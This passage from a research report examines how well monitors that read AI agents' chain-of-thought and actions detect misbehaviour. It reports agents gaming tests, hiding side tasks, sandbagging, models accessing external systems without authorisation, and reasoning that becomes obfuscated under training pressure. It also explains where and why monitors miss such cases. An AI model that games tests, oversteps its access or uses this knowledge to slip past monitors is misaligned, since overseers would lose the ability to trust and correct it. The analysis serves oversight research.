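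Fewer tasks also require written reasoning as models become able to complete harder tasks without it (their no-CoT capability). *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested this with chains of facts. A model might have to link an airline to the company that operates it, that company to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine for withholding pay. With six links, most of the seven models tested could no longer make the connection without written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't reach that point until 15 links.

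In July 2025, Scott Emmons and others argued that necessary reasoning is also hard to hide. On an easy task, the CoT may only justify an answer the model has already reached internally. On a hard task, the model does part of its reasoning in the text, so if it leaves out the incriminating steps, it may be unable to carry them out. By Duzan and Stickland's account of the results, some models let a hint change their answers without mentioning it, but none did when using the hint required several steps of arithmetic.

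Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, then checked how complete and readable necessary reasoning is under ordinary conditions. They collected correct answers by five models to very hard questions, including science, competition mathematics and abstract puzzles. Another model graded each CoT for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. Every model averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. However, a CoT can contain all of those steps and still omit something else that influenced the model's answer. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from faithfulness, and they present their scores as a complement to tests with evasive models.

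### Reasoning can be necessary and still leave out what matters

The formal analysis had already identified the weak point. If a model needs its CoT to choose its output, the CoT must carry information about the output. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, Anwar and colleagues show that this information splits into two parts:

I(A; C) = I(H; C) + I(A; C | H).

The first part is about harm, and the second is about everything else that distinguishes one output from another. Necessity guarantees that their sum is greater than zero, but the second part could make up the whole sum. For instance, the false repair's reasoning might explain why the agent changed one function rather than another without indicating that the repair is false.

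Lennart Bürger and colleagues looked for real cases. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* replaces the simple distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels. Its examples include an agent that cheats on a coding task, and the levels also apply to the shop's false repair.

| Level | What the written reasoning is needed for | The false repair |
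|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is simple, and so is the special case that fakes a solution |
| 1 | Reaching the output | The agent must reason to discover that it can't find the fault, but then adds the special case without further thought |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for | While reasoning about the code, the agent leans slightly, at many points, towards whatever would let the test pass |
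| 3.m | Processing that property in at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The agent has to work out an elaborate rule that passes the test without fixing the fault |

Each level in the table is stricter than the one above it. The usual argument for CoT monitoring is that dangerous acts are hard and so need reasoning. This establishes only Level 1. It shows that there will be reasoning, but not whether the harmful part of the process needs any.

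To test Levels 1 and 2, Bürger and colleagues used harmless prediction tasks. In the main one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient, including age, medication and laboratory values. The researchers removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still made the correct diagnosis. If p₁ is the success rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then

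R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers in which the fact must have made a difference. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then sex influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. The true share may be higher, because the model may also have used the patient's sex in cases that it would have got right anyway.

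Their monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning uses the fact, divided by R, with a maximum of 1. If the reasoning in the invented example used the patient's sex in 2% of correct answers, the score would be 0.1. A separate model judged whether the reasoning used the fact. Just repeating it at the start of the CoT, as models often do with all the patient's details, doesn't count.

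To reach Level 1, the researchers kept only cases in which the model, when made to answer without reasoning, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis. The CoT in these cases can't have been justifying an answer the model had already found. The researchers also required each fact to raise the success rate by at least eight percentage points, and estimated the rates from up to 2,000 CoTs per version of a case.

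With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact, so both scores were close to zero. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diseases, the reasoning also clearly understated the influence of sex and age.

A further experiment tested whether these influences had bypassed the reasoning. The researchers took CoTs that the model had written without knowing the fact and found where in each the model had settled on an answer. They then revealed the fact while keeping the model's reasoning, including its internal state, fixed. This shifted the answer by only 7% as much as usual for the patient's sex and 14% as much for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, which puts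 these failures at Level 2.

Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that CoT monitoring becomes reliable at Level 3.m once m is large enough, because it is hard for a model to devote many consecutive steps to something without writing about it. They think the experiments by Emmons and others were very likely at this level, which would explain why the two groups got such different results. They make exceptions for models rewarded in training for satisfying a monitor, models with strong CoT controllability (the ability to shape their reasoning as instructed), and models whose reasoning is illegible.

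The medical result has limits. The models had at most 31 billion parameters, the tasks were benign, and the unstated influences may have been proper. One possible explanation in the paper is that normal laboratory values may differ between men and women, and the model applied the right ones without saying so. A doctor might do the same without concealing anything. But the result does show that even when an agent needs to reason, the absence of any improper influence from its written reasoning does not establish that there was none. A leaning towards whatever passes the test could influence an agent as the patient's sex influenced the diagnoses, without being mentioned in its reasoning.

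### What tests of faithfulness have found

Researchers documented unstated influences before reasoning models existed, in experiments that Duzan and Stickland summarise. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that the order of the answers in a prompt, or demographic details, could steer a model's choice without the model mentioning it. That same year, Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness varied by task and often declined as models became more capable. Later experiments with planted hints found unstated influences in reasoning models too. A model can usually act on a hint without working anything out, so most of these results belong at Level 0 and provide little evidence about reasoning that a model needs.

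In a modern version, Duzan and Stickland gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant remark that pushed against the model's usual preference. When a model switched its choice, a monitor read its reasoning and judged whether the remark had played a role. The monitor detected the remark's influence in 16% of switches when the remark was a casual aside, and in 62% when the user told the model to act on the remark and keep quiet about it. Tests that order a model to hide something may therefore overstate how well a monitor detects influences when no such order is given.

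The monitor's detection rate varied widely between tasks. When models chose which software library to use for a program, the monitor detected the influence of casual remarks in 93% of switches. When the only influence was a pattern in the position of correct answers to earlier questions, it detected that influence in 5% of switches for six of the seven models and 75% for the seventh, Grok 3 Mini. In the everyday choices, detection fell to 5% when the models were given instructions that a developer might add to keep them focused on practical matters, although the remarks remained almost as influential.

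The researchers also rewrote some of the remarks as the chains of facts described earlier, so that a model had to reason to understand them. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This looks like a test of the Level 3.m hypothesis, and the result is mixed. Detection was much more likely when the model had to reason about the influence, but the monitor still missed about half of the switches. The remark may not have caused some of those switches, because, as Bürger and colleagues point out, a model's answer can change by chance between two runs. But Duzan and Stickland selected choices on which the models' preferences were stable, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. For the Claude models, the monitor also saw only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't release the full text.

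AISI studied misbehaviour rather than harmless nudges, and found that models often don't reason about their cheating. Its researchers identified the cheating with a monitor that read both reasoning and actions, then examined what the models had written about those steps. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to reason before each action, rarely produced any reasoning for the step that broke the rules. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI concludes that neither self-reports nor the CoT is a robust way to identify cheating. Its monitor may also have missed some cases, including any that neither the reasoning nor the actions revealed.

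The best evidence on the other side concerns how informative explanations are on average. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then tried to predict the original model's answer to a slightly different question, for example about a patient of another age, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and a perfect score, depending on the model.

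Any sensible explanation might help a little, so the researchers swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations closed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the gap than these substitutes did, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. This modest difference suggests that the explanations contain information about the model that other models could not supply. Most of the experiments used explanations written for users, but the conclusions were the same for chains of thought.

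*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable because they overlook how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues partly answer this second objection. For two of their models, they calculated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have closed 78% and 91% of the gap, while the explanations closed about 35% in both cases. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but most of it comes from what the explanations left out or got wrong.

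They also found that in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve.

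### Omission at random and omission where it matters

An average shows how often reasoning leaves things out, but not when. If agents leave out the revealing detail at random, the only harm is that the CoT-only monitor becomes less sensitive. Its misses remain independent of the action-only monitor's, and developers can estimate the omission rate on harmless tasks. Long runs also give the monitor more chances to see the agent's intent. An agent that fails to mention its intent 30% of the time at each of five steps, independently, will leave it out of all five in only about one run in 400.

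Om ission concentrated in harmful runs is a different problem. Suppose the action-only monitor misses 20% of harmful runs, and the CoT-only monitor catches a harmful run whenever the agent admits the harm in its reasoning. The three agents below would look the same in a test on harmless tasks.

| Pattern of omission | Harmless tasks | Harmful runs | Both monitors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 30% | 6% |
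| Concentrated in harmful runs | 30% | 90% | 18% |
| Concentrated in harmful runs whose actions look innocent | 30% | 30% | 18% |

With the second agent, the monitors' misses are still independent, but the CoT-only monitor is nearly useless. With the third agent, the CoT-only monitor has a fairly low miss rate of 30%, but it catches only a tenth of what the action-only monitor misses.

The experiments above don't settle which of these agents real ones resemble, though omission clearly depends on the subject. The explanations collected by Mayne and colleagues were least informative on moral dilemmas, where they closed 6% of the gap, compared with 43% on diabetes. But the researchers found little sign that models were hiding social bias in particular. When models predicted income, for instance, their explanations misled more often about the role of education and occupation than about the role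 of race or sex. The researchers leave open how faithfulness in such benign settings relates to faithfulness when a model has a motive to mislead.

AISI's study comes closer to showing that models omit reasoning more often in harmful runs, because the reasoning was missing before the steps that broke the rules. But it doesn't report how often the same models wrote no reasoning before permitted steps. If Opus 4.7 rarely writes reasoning before any routine command, its failure to do so before a forbidden one is no evidence that harmful runs are different. Training and deliberate concealment could both concentrate omission in harmful runs, but it could also happen without either, because some kinds of misbehaviour take less thought than others.

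The levels of necessity suggest that this would help with the overt and subtle false repairs, if the ones that take little thought are easy to recognise in the code and the agent has to work out the others in writing. They also suggest that the pair would do worst at Level 2, where a slight bias runs through the agent's whole analysis. The agent can then sincerely conclude that the shop rounds small orders down, and neither its reasoning nor its rule looks wrong.

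## How much has reading the reasoning improved detection in tests?

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their agents worked on programming tasks and sometimes cheated by exploiting the tests that graded their work instead of solving the problem. A monitor that saw only the agents' actions caught about 60% of the cheating, while one that could read their reasoning caught about 95%. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the monitor could be a general-purpose model weaker than the reasoning model it watched.

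The study called the better monitor a CoT monitor, but that monitor appears to have read the agent's actions as well. If so, it was a full-context monitor, and the 35-percentage-point difference is uplift, the gain in detection from adding the reasoning to the actions. This difference doesn't show what a CoT-only monitor would have caught, so it can't show whether the reasoning or the actions are better evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also limits the result to the models, tasks and kinds of cheating in the study, and notes that after heavy training against the monitor, agents still cheated while their reasoning looked benign.

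### Agents with a second task

METR's January 2026 evaluation covered a wider range of behaviour. Each agent had a main task, such as looking up an election result or completing a machine learning exercise, and a side task to carry out without alerting the monitor. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript, but not the side task instruction, and had to judge whether the agent was doing anything besides its main task. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks. Some side tasks resembled real harm, such as installing software with a known security flaw, and others were harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a list.

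These are METR's average catch rates for runs in which the agent completed its side task, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Agent | Monitor reads actions only | Monitor also reads reasoning | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

The GPT-5 result is a substantial improvement for an overseer. By the earlier calculation for silent monitors, an action-only monitor that raises no alarm cuts the odds that the run was harmful by a factor of about 2. If the monitor also reads the reasoning, its silence cuts them by a factor of 4.75. Reading the reasoning has a smaller effect on how reliable the alarms are. If one run in 100 is harmful, about 10% of alarms would be genuine without the reasoning and 14% with it, because false alarms from the 99 harmless runs outnumber real ones either way.

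The much smaller gain for Claude has at least two possible explanations. Monitors caught Claude fairly often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. When they were shown reasoning, they saw only a summary of Claude's but the full text of GPT-5's. METR cautions against comparing the two agents directly, since they completed different sets of side tasks and some transcripts were too long for some monitors.

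The figures are also uncertain. METR first reported that reading the reasoning raised the catch rate against GPT-5 from 39% to 92%. It later corrected this to a rise from 30% to 88%, and in July 2026 to the current figures of 52% to 80%, so the reported gain is now about half what it was at first. Each threshold depended on about six of the 120 innocent runs, which made METR's confidence intervals up to about 50 percentage points wide.

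The 28-point uplift is also a net figure, because reading the reasoning can lead a monitor to flag some runs it would otherwise have missed and to clear others it would otherwise have flagged. If both GPT-5 figures came from the same 100 harmful runs, the monitor could have gained 28 detections and lost none, or gained 48 and lost 20. For Claude, the possibilities range from six gains and no losses to 28 gains and 22 losses. The uplift can therefore be small even when the reasoning gives the monitor a lot of new information, if the monitor uses it badly.

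### What OpenAI found when it replaced one model with the next

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares all three kinds of monitor, which makes it more useful here than a test of uplift alone. It sets GPT-6 Astra against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under what OpenAI calls non-adversarial conditions, meaning that the researchers did nothing to change what the models revealed to the monitors. (They also tested Astra with instructions to avoid detection.)

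OpenAI used a suite of evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Melody Guan and colleagues. In each one, a model performs a task and a monitor answers one of three kinds of questions about what the model did.

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few routes to the solution, and the monitor has to say which steps it took.
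- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to detect a property of the output that the researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score, called g-mean², combines recall with the false-positive rate:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

A monitor that flags every run scores zero, but monitors with the same score can miss different shares of harmful runs. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.72, and so does one with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, although the first misses twice as many harmful runs.

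For both models, monitors that could read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better on average than monitors that saw only the actions. From Sol to Astra, the action-only score rose, while the CoT-only score fell at most lengths of reasoning, though by less when the reasoning was long. The full-context score also fell at most output lengths, so any gain from more revealing actions did not make up for the loss from less revealing reasoning.

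Most of the fall in the CoT-only score came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and it often left out or weakened evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI therefore compares the models in two ways. Comparing them at equal reasoning length shows whether the same amount of reasoning has become less informative, and on several tests it mostly has not. Comparing them at the same reasoning setting shows what an overseer would get in practice. In that comparison, Astra scored lower on almost every test because it wrote much less.

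In two tests, the loss remained even when Astra reasoned at length. One involved destructive actions. The other, Patient Opinion, used health questions with an intervention that shifted the model's answers. In Patient Opinion, Astra's reasoning tended to justify the answer on grounds that looked independent of the intervention, so the CoT-only monitor had trouble detecting its influence. But the action-only monitor did better with Astra than with Sol, because Astra's final answers more often cited the influence. Some of the evidence had apparently moved from the reasoning to the answer, which only the action-only monitor had access to.

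Not all of Astra's higher action-only scores reflect more openness. OpenAI attributes only two of the five largest gains to clearer or more faithful answers. In the third test, both models carried out the same covert side task, and Astra was worse at hiding it. OpenAI doesn't regard the other two gains as meaningful. One of them depends mostly on two runs by Sol that the monitor missed, which OpenAI attributes to Sol's long chains of thought confusing the monitor. That explanation is puzzling because an action-only monitor should not have seen any chain of thought.

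The choice of monitor may also have affected the comparison. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both models, so Sol was monitoring a copy of itself in one case. Anwar and colleagues' analysis suggests that a copy of the agent is better placed to predict what will follow from the agent's reasoning. Sol's CoT-only score may therefore be higher partly because its reasoning was easier for the monitor to interpret. Using a third model as the monitor could test this.

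The scores moved in opposite directions, which is mildly encouraging for independence. Whatever made Astra's reasoning less revealing did not, under ordinary conditions, make its actions less revealing too. But this compares averages between two models, so it doesn't show whether, for either model, the runs with uninformative reasoning were also the runs with innocent-looking actions.

### Gemini and Claude

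In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring and found that all three now report uplift in some form. OpenAI was the first to include it in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Google DeepMind compares action-only, CoT-only and combined monitors for Gemini 4 Argon. The company describes the model's monitorability as "more challenging compared to past models", but still considers its reasoning legible and informative and found no spontaneous obfuscation. OpenAI's account of Astra describes a change in the same direction. The audit records which comparisons the developers make but not each monitor's recall, so we can't tell from it whether the loss was of similar size.

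Anthropic uses SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent has a harmful side task, to compare monitors that can read the agent's reasoning with monitors that can't. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

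Anthropic has also tried its monitors on real incidents. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. New monitors that read the reasoning after a run caught three of the cases but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the run as harmless.

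Other safeguards would have helped. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and a separate set of classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents that the company examined in depth. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a recall rate, but they give a concrete case in which reading the reasoning led a monitor to excuse behaviour it should have flagged. The monitor failed even though Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it was doing.

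### Why the two monitors seem to complement each other

Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Red-Handed* that reading the reasoning helped most with subtle misbehaviour but could do worse than reading the actions when the misbehaviour was overt. Each monitor did comparatively well where the other did poorly, which is the pattern that made the joint miss rate lower than the product of the separate miss rates in the earlier example of overt and subtle false repairs.

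As in that example, the reasoning can show whether an ambiguous action is misbehaviour. When the misbehaviour is overt, the actions are enough to identify it, and the reasoning can only confirm that verdict or cast doubt on it. For example, an agent that deletes a company's backups may have written a persuasive paragraph about saving disk space. That paragraph can't sway someone who sees only the deletion, but anyone who relies on it alone may not realise how much the agent deleted.

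OpenAI's evaluations with Astra indicate that an action-only monitor can flag many highly destructive actions, but that subtler misbehaviour such as sandbagging is hard to identify without the reasoning. Similarly, when METR's strongest monitors failed, they tended to fail on side tasks that required very little visible action, where most of the work took place in the reasoning.

Even if the two monitors have complementary strengths, they may miss some of the same subtle cases. METR observed monitors that described an odd action accurately but judged it too innocent to flag. A monitor that is too lenient about odd actions may be equally lenient about odd remarks in the reasoning. If researchers classify cases as subtle because an action-only monitor did badly on them, that monitor's weakness on subtle cases partly results from the classification. The CoT monitor's performance on the two groups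 is the independent part of the finding.

### Why separate recall figures leave the joint rate open

If a CoT-only monitor had achieved the 95% recall in the study by Baker and colleagues, it would have missed 5% of cheats, compared with 40% for the action-only monitor. By the limits derived earlier, the joint miss rate could be from 0 to 5%, while independence would predict 2%. The possibilities for 1,000 cheats are shown below.

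| How the misses overlap | Both miss | CoT-only catches, of the 400 that action-only misses | Action-only catches, of the 50 that CoT-only misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0 | 400 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
| As under independence | 20 | 380 (95%) | 30 (60%) |
| As much as possible | 50 | 350 (87.5%) | 0 (0%) |

The CoT-only monitor catches at least seven eighths of the cheats that the action-only monitor misses, which would be enough to justify reading the reasoning. But the action-only monitor might catch every cheat that escapes the CoT-only monitor, or none of them, so these figures would not justify treating it as a backup.

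That matters most if the reasoning later becomes less informative. The action-only monitor catches 60% of cheats overall, but it will catch a smaller share of those the reasoning no longer reveals if they are mainly subtle. An overseer who has only the two recall figures can't predict that share.

Anthropic's incidents show the same problem on a very small scale. The monitors that read the reasoning missed one incident, and the classifiers in the coding products would have let one of three through. We can't tell from the counts alone whether both missed the same incident. If they did, the two safeguards together would still have missed it, but otherwise they would have caught all three.

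### Why a full-context score is not the missing number

A full-context monitor is given everything that the two narrower monitors are given, but its miss rate can be higher or lower than their joint miss rate, the share of harmful runs that both miss. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful runs, the action-only monitor misses 40, the CoT-only monitor misses 30 and the full-context monitor misses 20. All three rows below fit those figures.

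| Runs that both narrower monitors miss | Of these, the full-context monitor catches | Runs it misses that a narrower monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 8 | 0 |

In the first row, the full-context monitor disregards good evidence, as when reassuring reasoning leads it to pass a suspicious edit. A company would then do better to run two separate monitors and investigate when either raises an alarm. In the last row, the full-context monitor finds evidence that exists only in the combination of reasoning and actions. For example, the agent might write that it will keep the original price list and then replace it. The statement and the action are each harmless alone, and only a monitor that sees both can detect the contradiction, so two separate monitors would be the worse choice.

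The length of the reasoning can also affect detection. When METR added the reasoning, some transcripts became too long for the weaker monitors to process, and METR counted those runs as if the monitor had found nothing suspicious. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in this way on 23% of all its runs. A full-context monitor may therefore miss a run because the reasoning was too long, even if it was informative.

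A fair comparison also requires equal numbers of false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless runs can together flag up to 10%, so a full-context monitor set to flag 5% may catch fewer harmful runs than the pair for that reason alone. Researchers could raise the thresholds of the two narrower monitors until the pair also flags 5% of harmless runs, then count how many harmful runs it still catches.

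None of these studies reports a reliable joint miss rate. METR could not have calculated one because it had no CoT-only monitor. OpenAI ran both kinds of monitor on the same evaluations but reports a separate score for each. For tests in which each run has a definite label, it should be able to calculate the joint rate from data it already holds. *A False Average* (2026) comes closest. It reports how a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning scored the cheats that an action-only monitor missed, but there were too few of these cheats to estimate a reliable rate.

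Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish the performance of action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors, with gains and losses broken down by type of threat. The breakdown would be useful for showing whether the action-only and CoT-only monitors are weak on the same types of threat, but it would not show how often both miss the same cases within each type.

### What the evaluations measure, and how well

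Most of these tests don't directly measure how well a monitor would catch the harm that an overseer wants to prevent. An intervention test shows whether a model discloses what influenced it, and a process test shows whether it writes down its steps. Both are relevant to whether reasoning is informative, but a model could do well on them and still leave sabotage out of its reasoning, or do badly on them and never harm anyone. Only the tests of outcome properties require a monitor to detect misbehaviour, and some of those involve nothing harmful, so an average over all three kinds doesn't measure the share of harmful acts that a monitor would catch. METR also uses its side tasks as a proxy for sabotage, but catching an agent that is secretly counting fruit may require different skills from catching one that is weakening a safety test.

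Intervention tests also can't measure how often two monitors miss the same run (their joint miss rate), which bears directly on whether the monitors are independent. The formula that Bürger and colleagues used gives the smallest share of answers in which a hint must have made the difference, but it doesn't identify those answers. Researchers can therefore estimate whether a monitor reports the influence about as often as they would expect, but they can't tell whether it missed the influence in a particular run. This means they can't count the runs that both monitors missed, however many such tests a developer adds.

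The tests that have a definite answer for each run often contain few positive cases. OpenAI reports a result for an outcome-property test if it has at least three. With three cases, a single miss lowers recall by 33 percentage points. Runs that both monitors miss are rarer than runs that a given monitor misses, so measuring the joint miss rate takes more data. If the true joint rate were 2%, a test with 100 harmful runs would contain two joint misses on average, and about one such test in eight would contain none.

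For intervention tests, OpenAI sets a different minimum, requiring that the change to the prompt have a detectable effect in at least 10% of cases. Hints that influence one model may not influence another, so their scores may be based on different questions. If only the more persuasive hints influence a newer model, its score may change even though it is as likely as its predecessor to disclose any given hint.

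Label errors are a more serious problem for joint misses than for ordinary recall. Suppose an agent finds an honest solution to a programming task that was meant to be impossible without cheating. If the grader records the solution as a cheat, both monitors will probably, and correctly, not flag it, and the test will count a joint miss.

A small share of mislabelled runs can make independent monitors look dependent. Suppose 1,000 runs are labelled as cheating, but 30 are actually honest, and the two monitors err independently within each group. If they miss 40% and 5% of the 970 real cheats, they jointly miss about 19. If each has a 5% false-positive rate on the 30 honest runs, both stay silent on about 27. The measured joint miss rate is then 4.6%, while the product of the measured separate rates, 41.7% and 7.7%, is only 3.2%, so the monitors seem to share a weakness that they don't have.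 OpenAI's researchers found similar errors when they read transcripts from a test of whether models ask for confirmation before certain actions. Most of the CoT-only monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader about what had happened or what counted.

Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by leaving out the worst cases. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its records. After a first search missed one of them, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This search found the four incidents again and no others of similar severity. But if another incident had looked harmless to Claude in both its reasoning and its actions, it would never have entered the set on which Anthropic tested its monitors. A collection of real incidents will therefore tend to contain too few joint misses,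 unless people discover some by other means, such as a complaint from the affected organisation.

Finally, METR found that more capable monitors caught more side tasks and that more capable agents got more of them past a given monitor. A catch rate therefore applies only to one pairing of agent and monitor, and a developer that replaces either needs a new measurement. METR also made little effort to optimize its monitors or agents, and expects that both could do considerably better.

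Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Davies and Bearman note that the developers use different tasks, experimental conditions and measures, and rely mainly on private evaluations that outsiders can't easily repeat. They suggest that independent evaluators with deeper access repeat the audit. They also recommend that tests of uplift include a scenario in which the agent's reasoning is biased rather than deceptive, like that of Mythos 5. Such a test would show how often reading the reasoning leads a monitor to dismiss something it would otherwise have flagged, which can't be seen from an average improvement in recall.

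## How does training change what written reasoning is worth as evidence?

A monitor's catch rate is measured on an agent at a particular point in its training. Further training can lower that rate even if the monitor stays the same, and can also cause two monitors whose misses were unrelated to start missing the same runs. Both risks are greatest when training rewards depend partly on a monitor's verdicts.

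### What survives training against a monitor

Suppose an agent sometimes cheats openly, stating the plan in its reasoning, and sometimes quietly. A CoT-only monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of quiet cheating. Before training, 900 of 1,000 cheating runs are open. In a simplified model of training, each round eliminates whatever the monitor flags. After k rounds, a kind of cheating that the monitor misses with probability m falls to mᵏ of its original count.

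| Rounds of training | Open | Quiet | All cheating runs | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 90 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 74 | 11% |

Training cuts cheating by 93%, but the monitor now misses nearly nine tenths of what remains, because training removed the cheating it was good at catching. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the monitor. Actual reinforcement learning can be worse than this simplified model, because it also makes rewarded behaviour more common. A quiet cheat that passes the tests earns full reward, so quiet cheating can grow to replace open cheating.

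Developers can produce the same effect without putting a monitor in the reward. If they use a CoT monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that agents exploit without mentioning it in their CoT, and the next model will train on tasks with those flaws. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a possible evolutionary pressure on the CoT across training runs.

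In the example, if an action-only monitor missed 20% of cheating before the training, and its misses were independent of the CoT-only monitor's, it would still miss 20% of the cheating that remains. The joint miss rate rises from 3.6% to about 18% only because the CoT-only monitor now misses much more. Multiplying the two miss rates still gives the correct joint rate, provided someone measures both again after the training.

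### How a reward can tie two monitors together

Training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning and acceptable-looking actions together changes what written reasoning is worth as evidence. If two monitors each independently miss 20% of 1,000 harmful runs, 40 runs escape both. Suppose training penalizes the agent separately for each monitor that flags a run, and each penalty halves the number of runs it applies to. Alternatively, suppose training rewards the agent only when neither monitor flags the run, and this multiplies the number of runs that escape both by ten without changing the number of other runs.

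| | Before training | Separate penalties | Reward only if neither objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 640 | 160 | 640 |
| Only the CoT-only monitor flags | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Only the action-only monitor flags | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Miss rate of each monitor | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Joint miss rate | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| Joint rate if independent | 4% | 11% | 17% |

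Separate penalties weaken both monitors but leave their misses independent. The all-or-nothing reward makes their misses dependent, because a run is rewarded only if it fools both monitors. Before training, the CoT-only monitor missed 20% of the runs that the action-only monitor missed. After training with this reward, it missed 71% of such runs.

Even separate penalties can make the two monitors' misses correlated if they apply to some tasks and not others. Suppose that after heavy training, each monitor misses 90% of harmful runs on the tasks the training covered and 20% on other tasks, and that the misses are independent within each group. If half of harmful runs come from each group, each monitor misses 55% overall. Both monitors miss the same run 42.5% of the time, compared with about 30% if their misses were independent overall.

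These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in a real model depends on how the developers combine the rewards and what the agent can learn. But the example shows why an overseer can't assume that a finding of independence from before such training still holds afterward.

### What happened when researchers penalised the reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested direct pressure on the reasoning of coding agents like those in their detection experiment. They added a CoT monitor's verdict to the reward, so that an agent lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, and compared these agents with ones trained normally. A little optimisation with this penalty could produce more capable and better-aligned agents, but with too much, the agents kept cheating at a substantial rate and the monitor largely stopped detecting it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on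 the experiment, says that direct pressure can bring this about quickly.

The monitor's alarms became rarer in both cases, so the researchers needed another way to detect cheating to tell whether an agent had stopped cheating or was just going unnoticed. This is an argument for keeping at least one detector out of training, so that its verdicts retain their value as evidence.

The same penalty can help in one case and do damage in another. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that earlier results were inconsistent, and proposes a framework based on whether the rewards for the output and for the reasoning conflict. The shop's false repair is an example of such a conflict. The agent earns a reward for passing the test whether or not the repair is honest, but loses one if it admits to a special case in its reasoning. An agent that can find the real fault can earn both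 rewards by repairing it, but one that can't does best by adding the special case and not mentioning it. The penalty is much less dangerous if the output reward also rules out false repairs, for instance because hidden tests check many other orders.

Developers may supervise reasoning for purposes other than making it look harmless, such as making it shorter or ensuring that it contains only valid steps. Korbak and colleagues think some such supervision could make models safer, and that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. But for an overseer who relies on both monitors, the loss is small only if it mostly affects runs that the action-only monitor catches anyway.

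### Pressure that reaches the reasoning through the output

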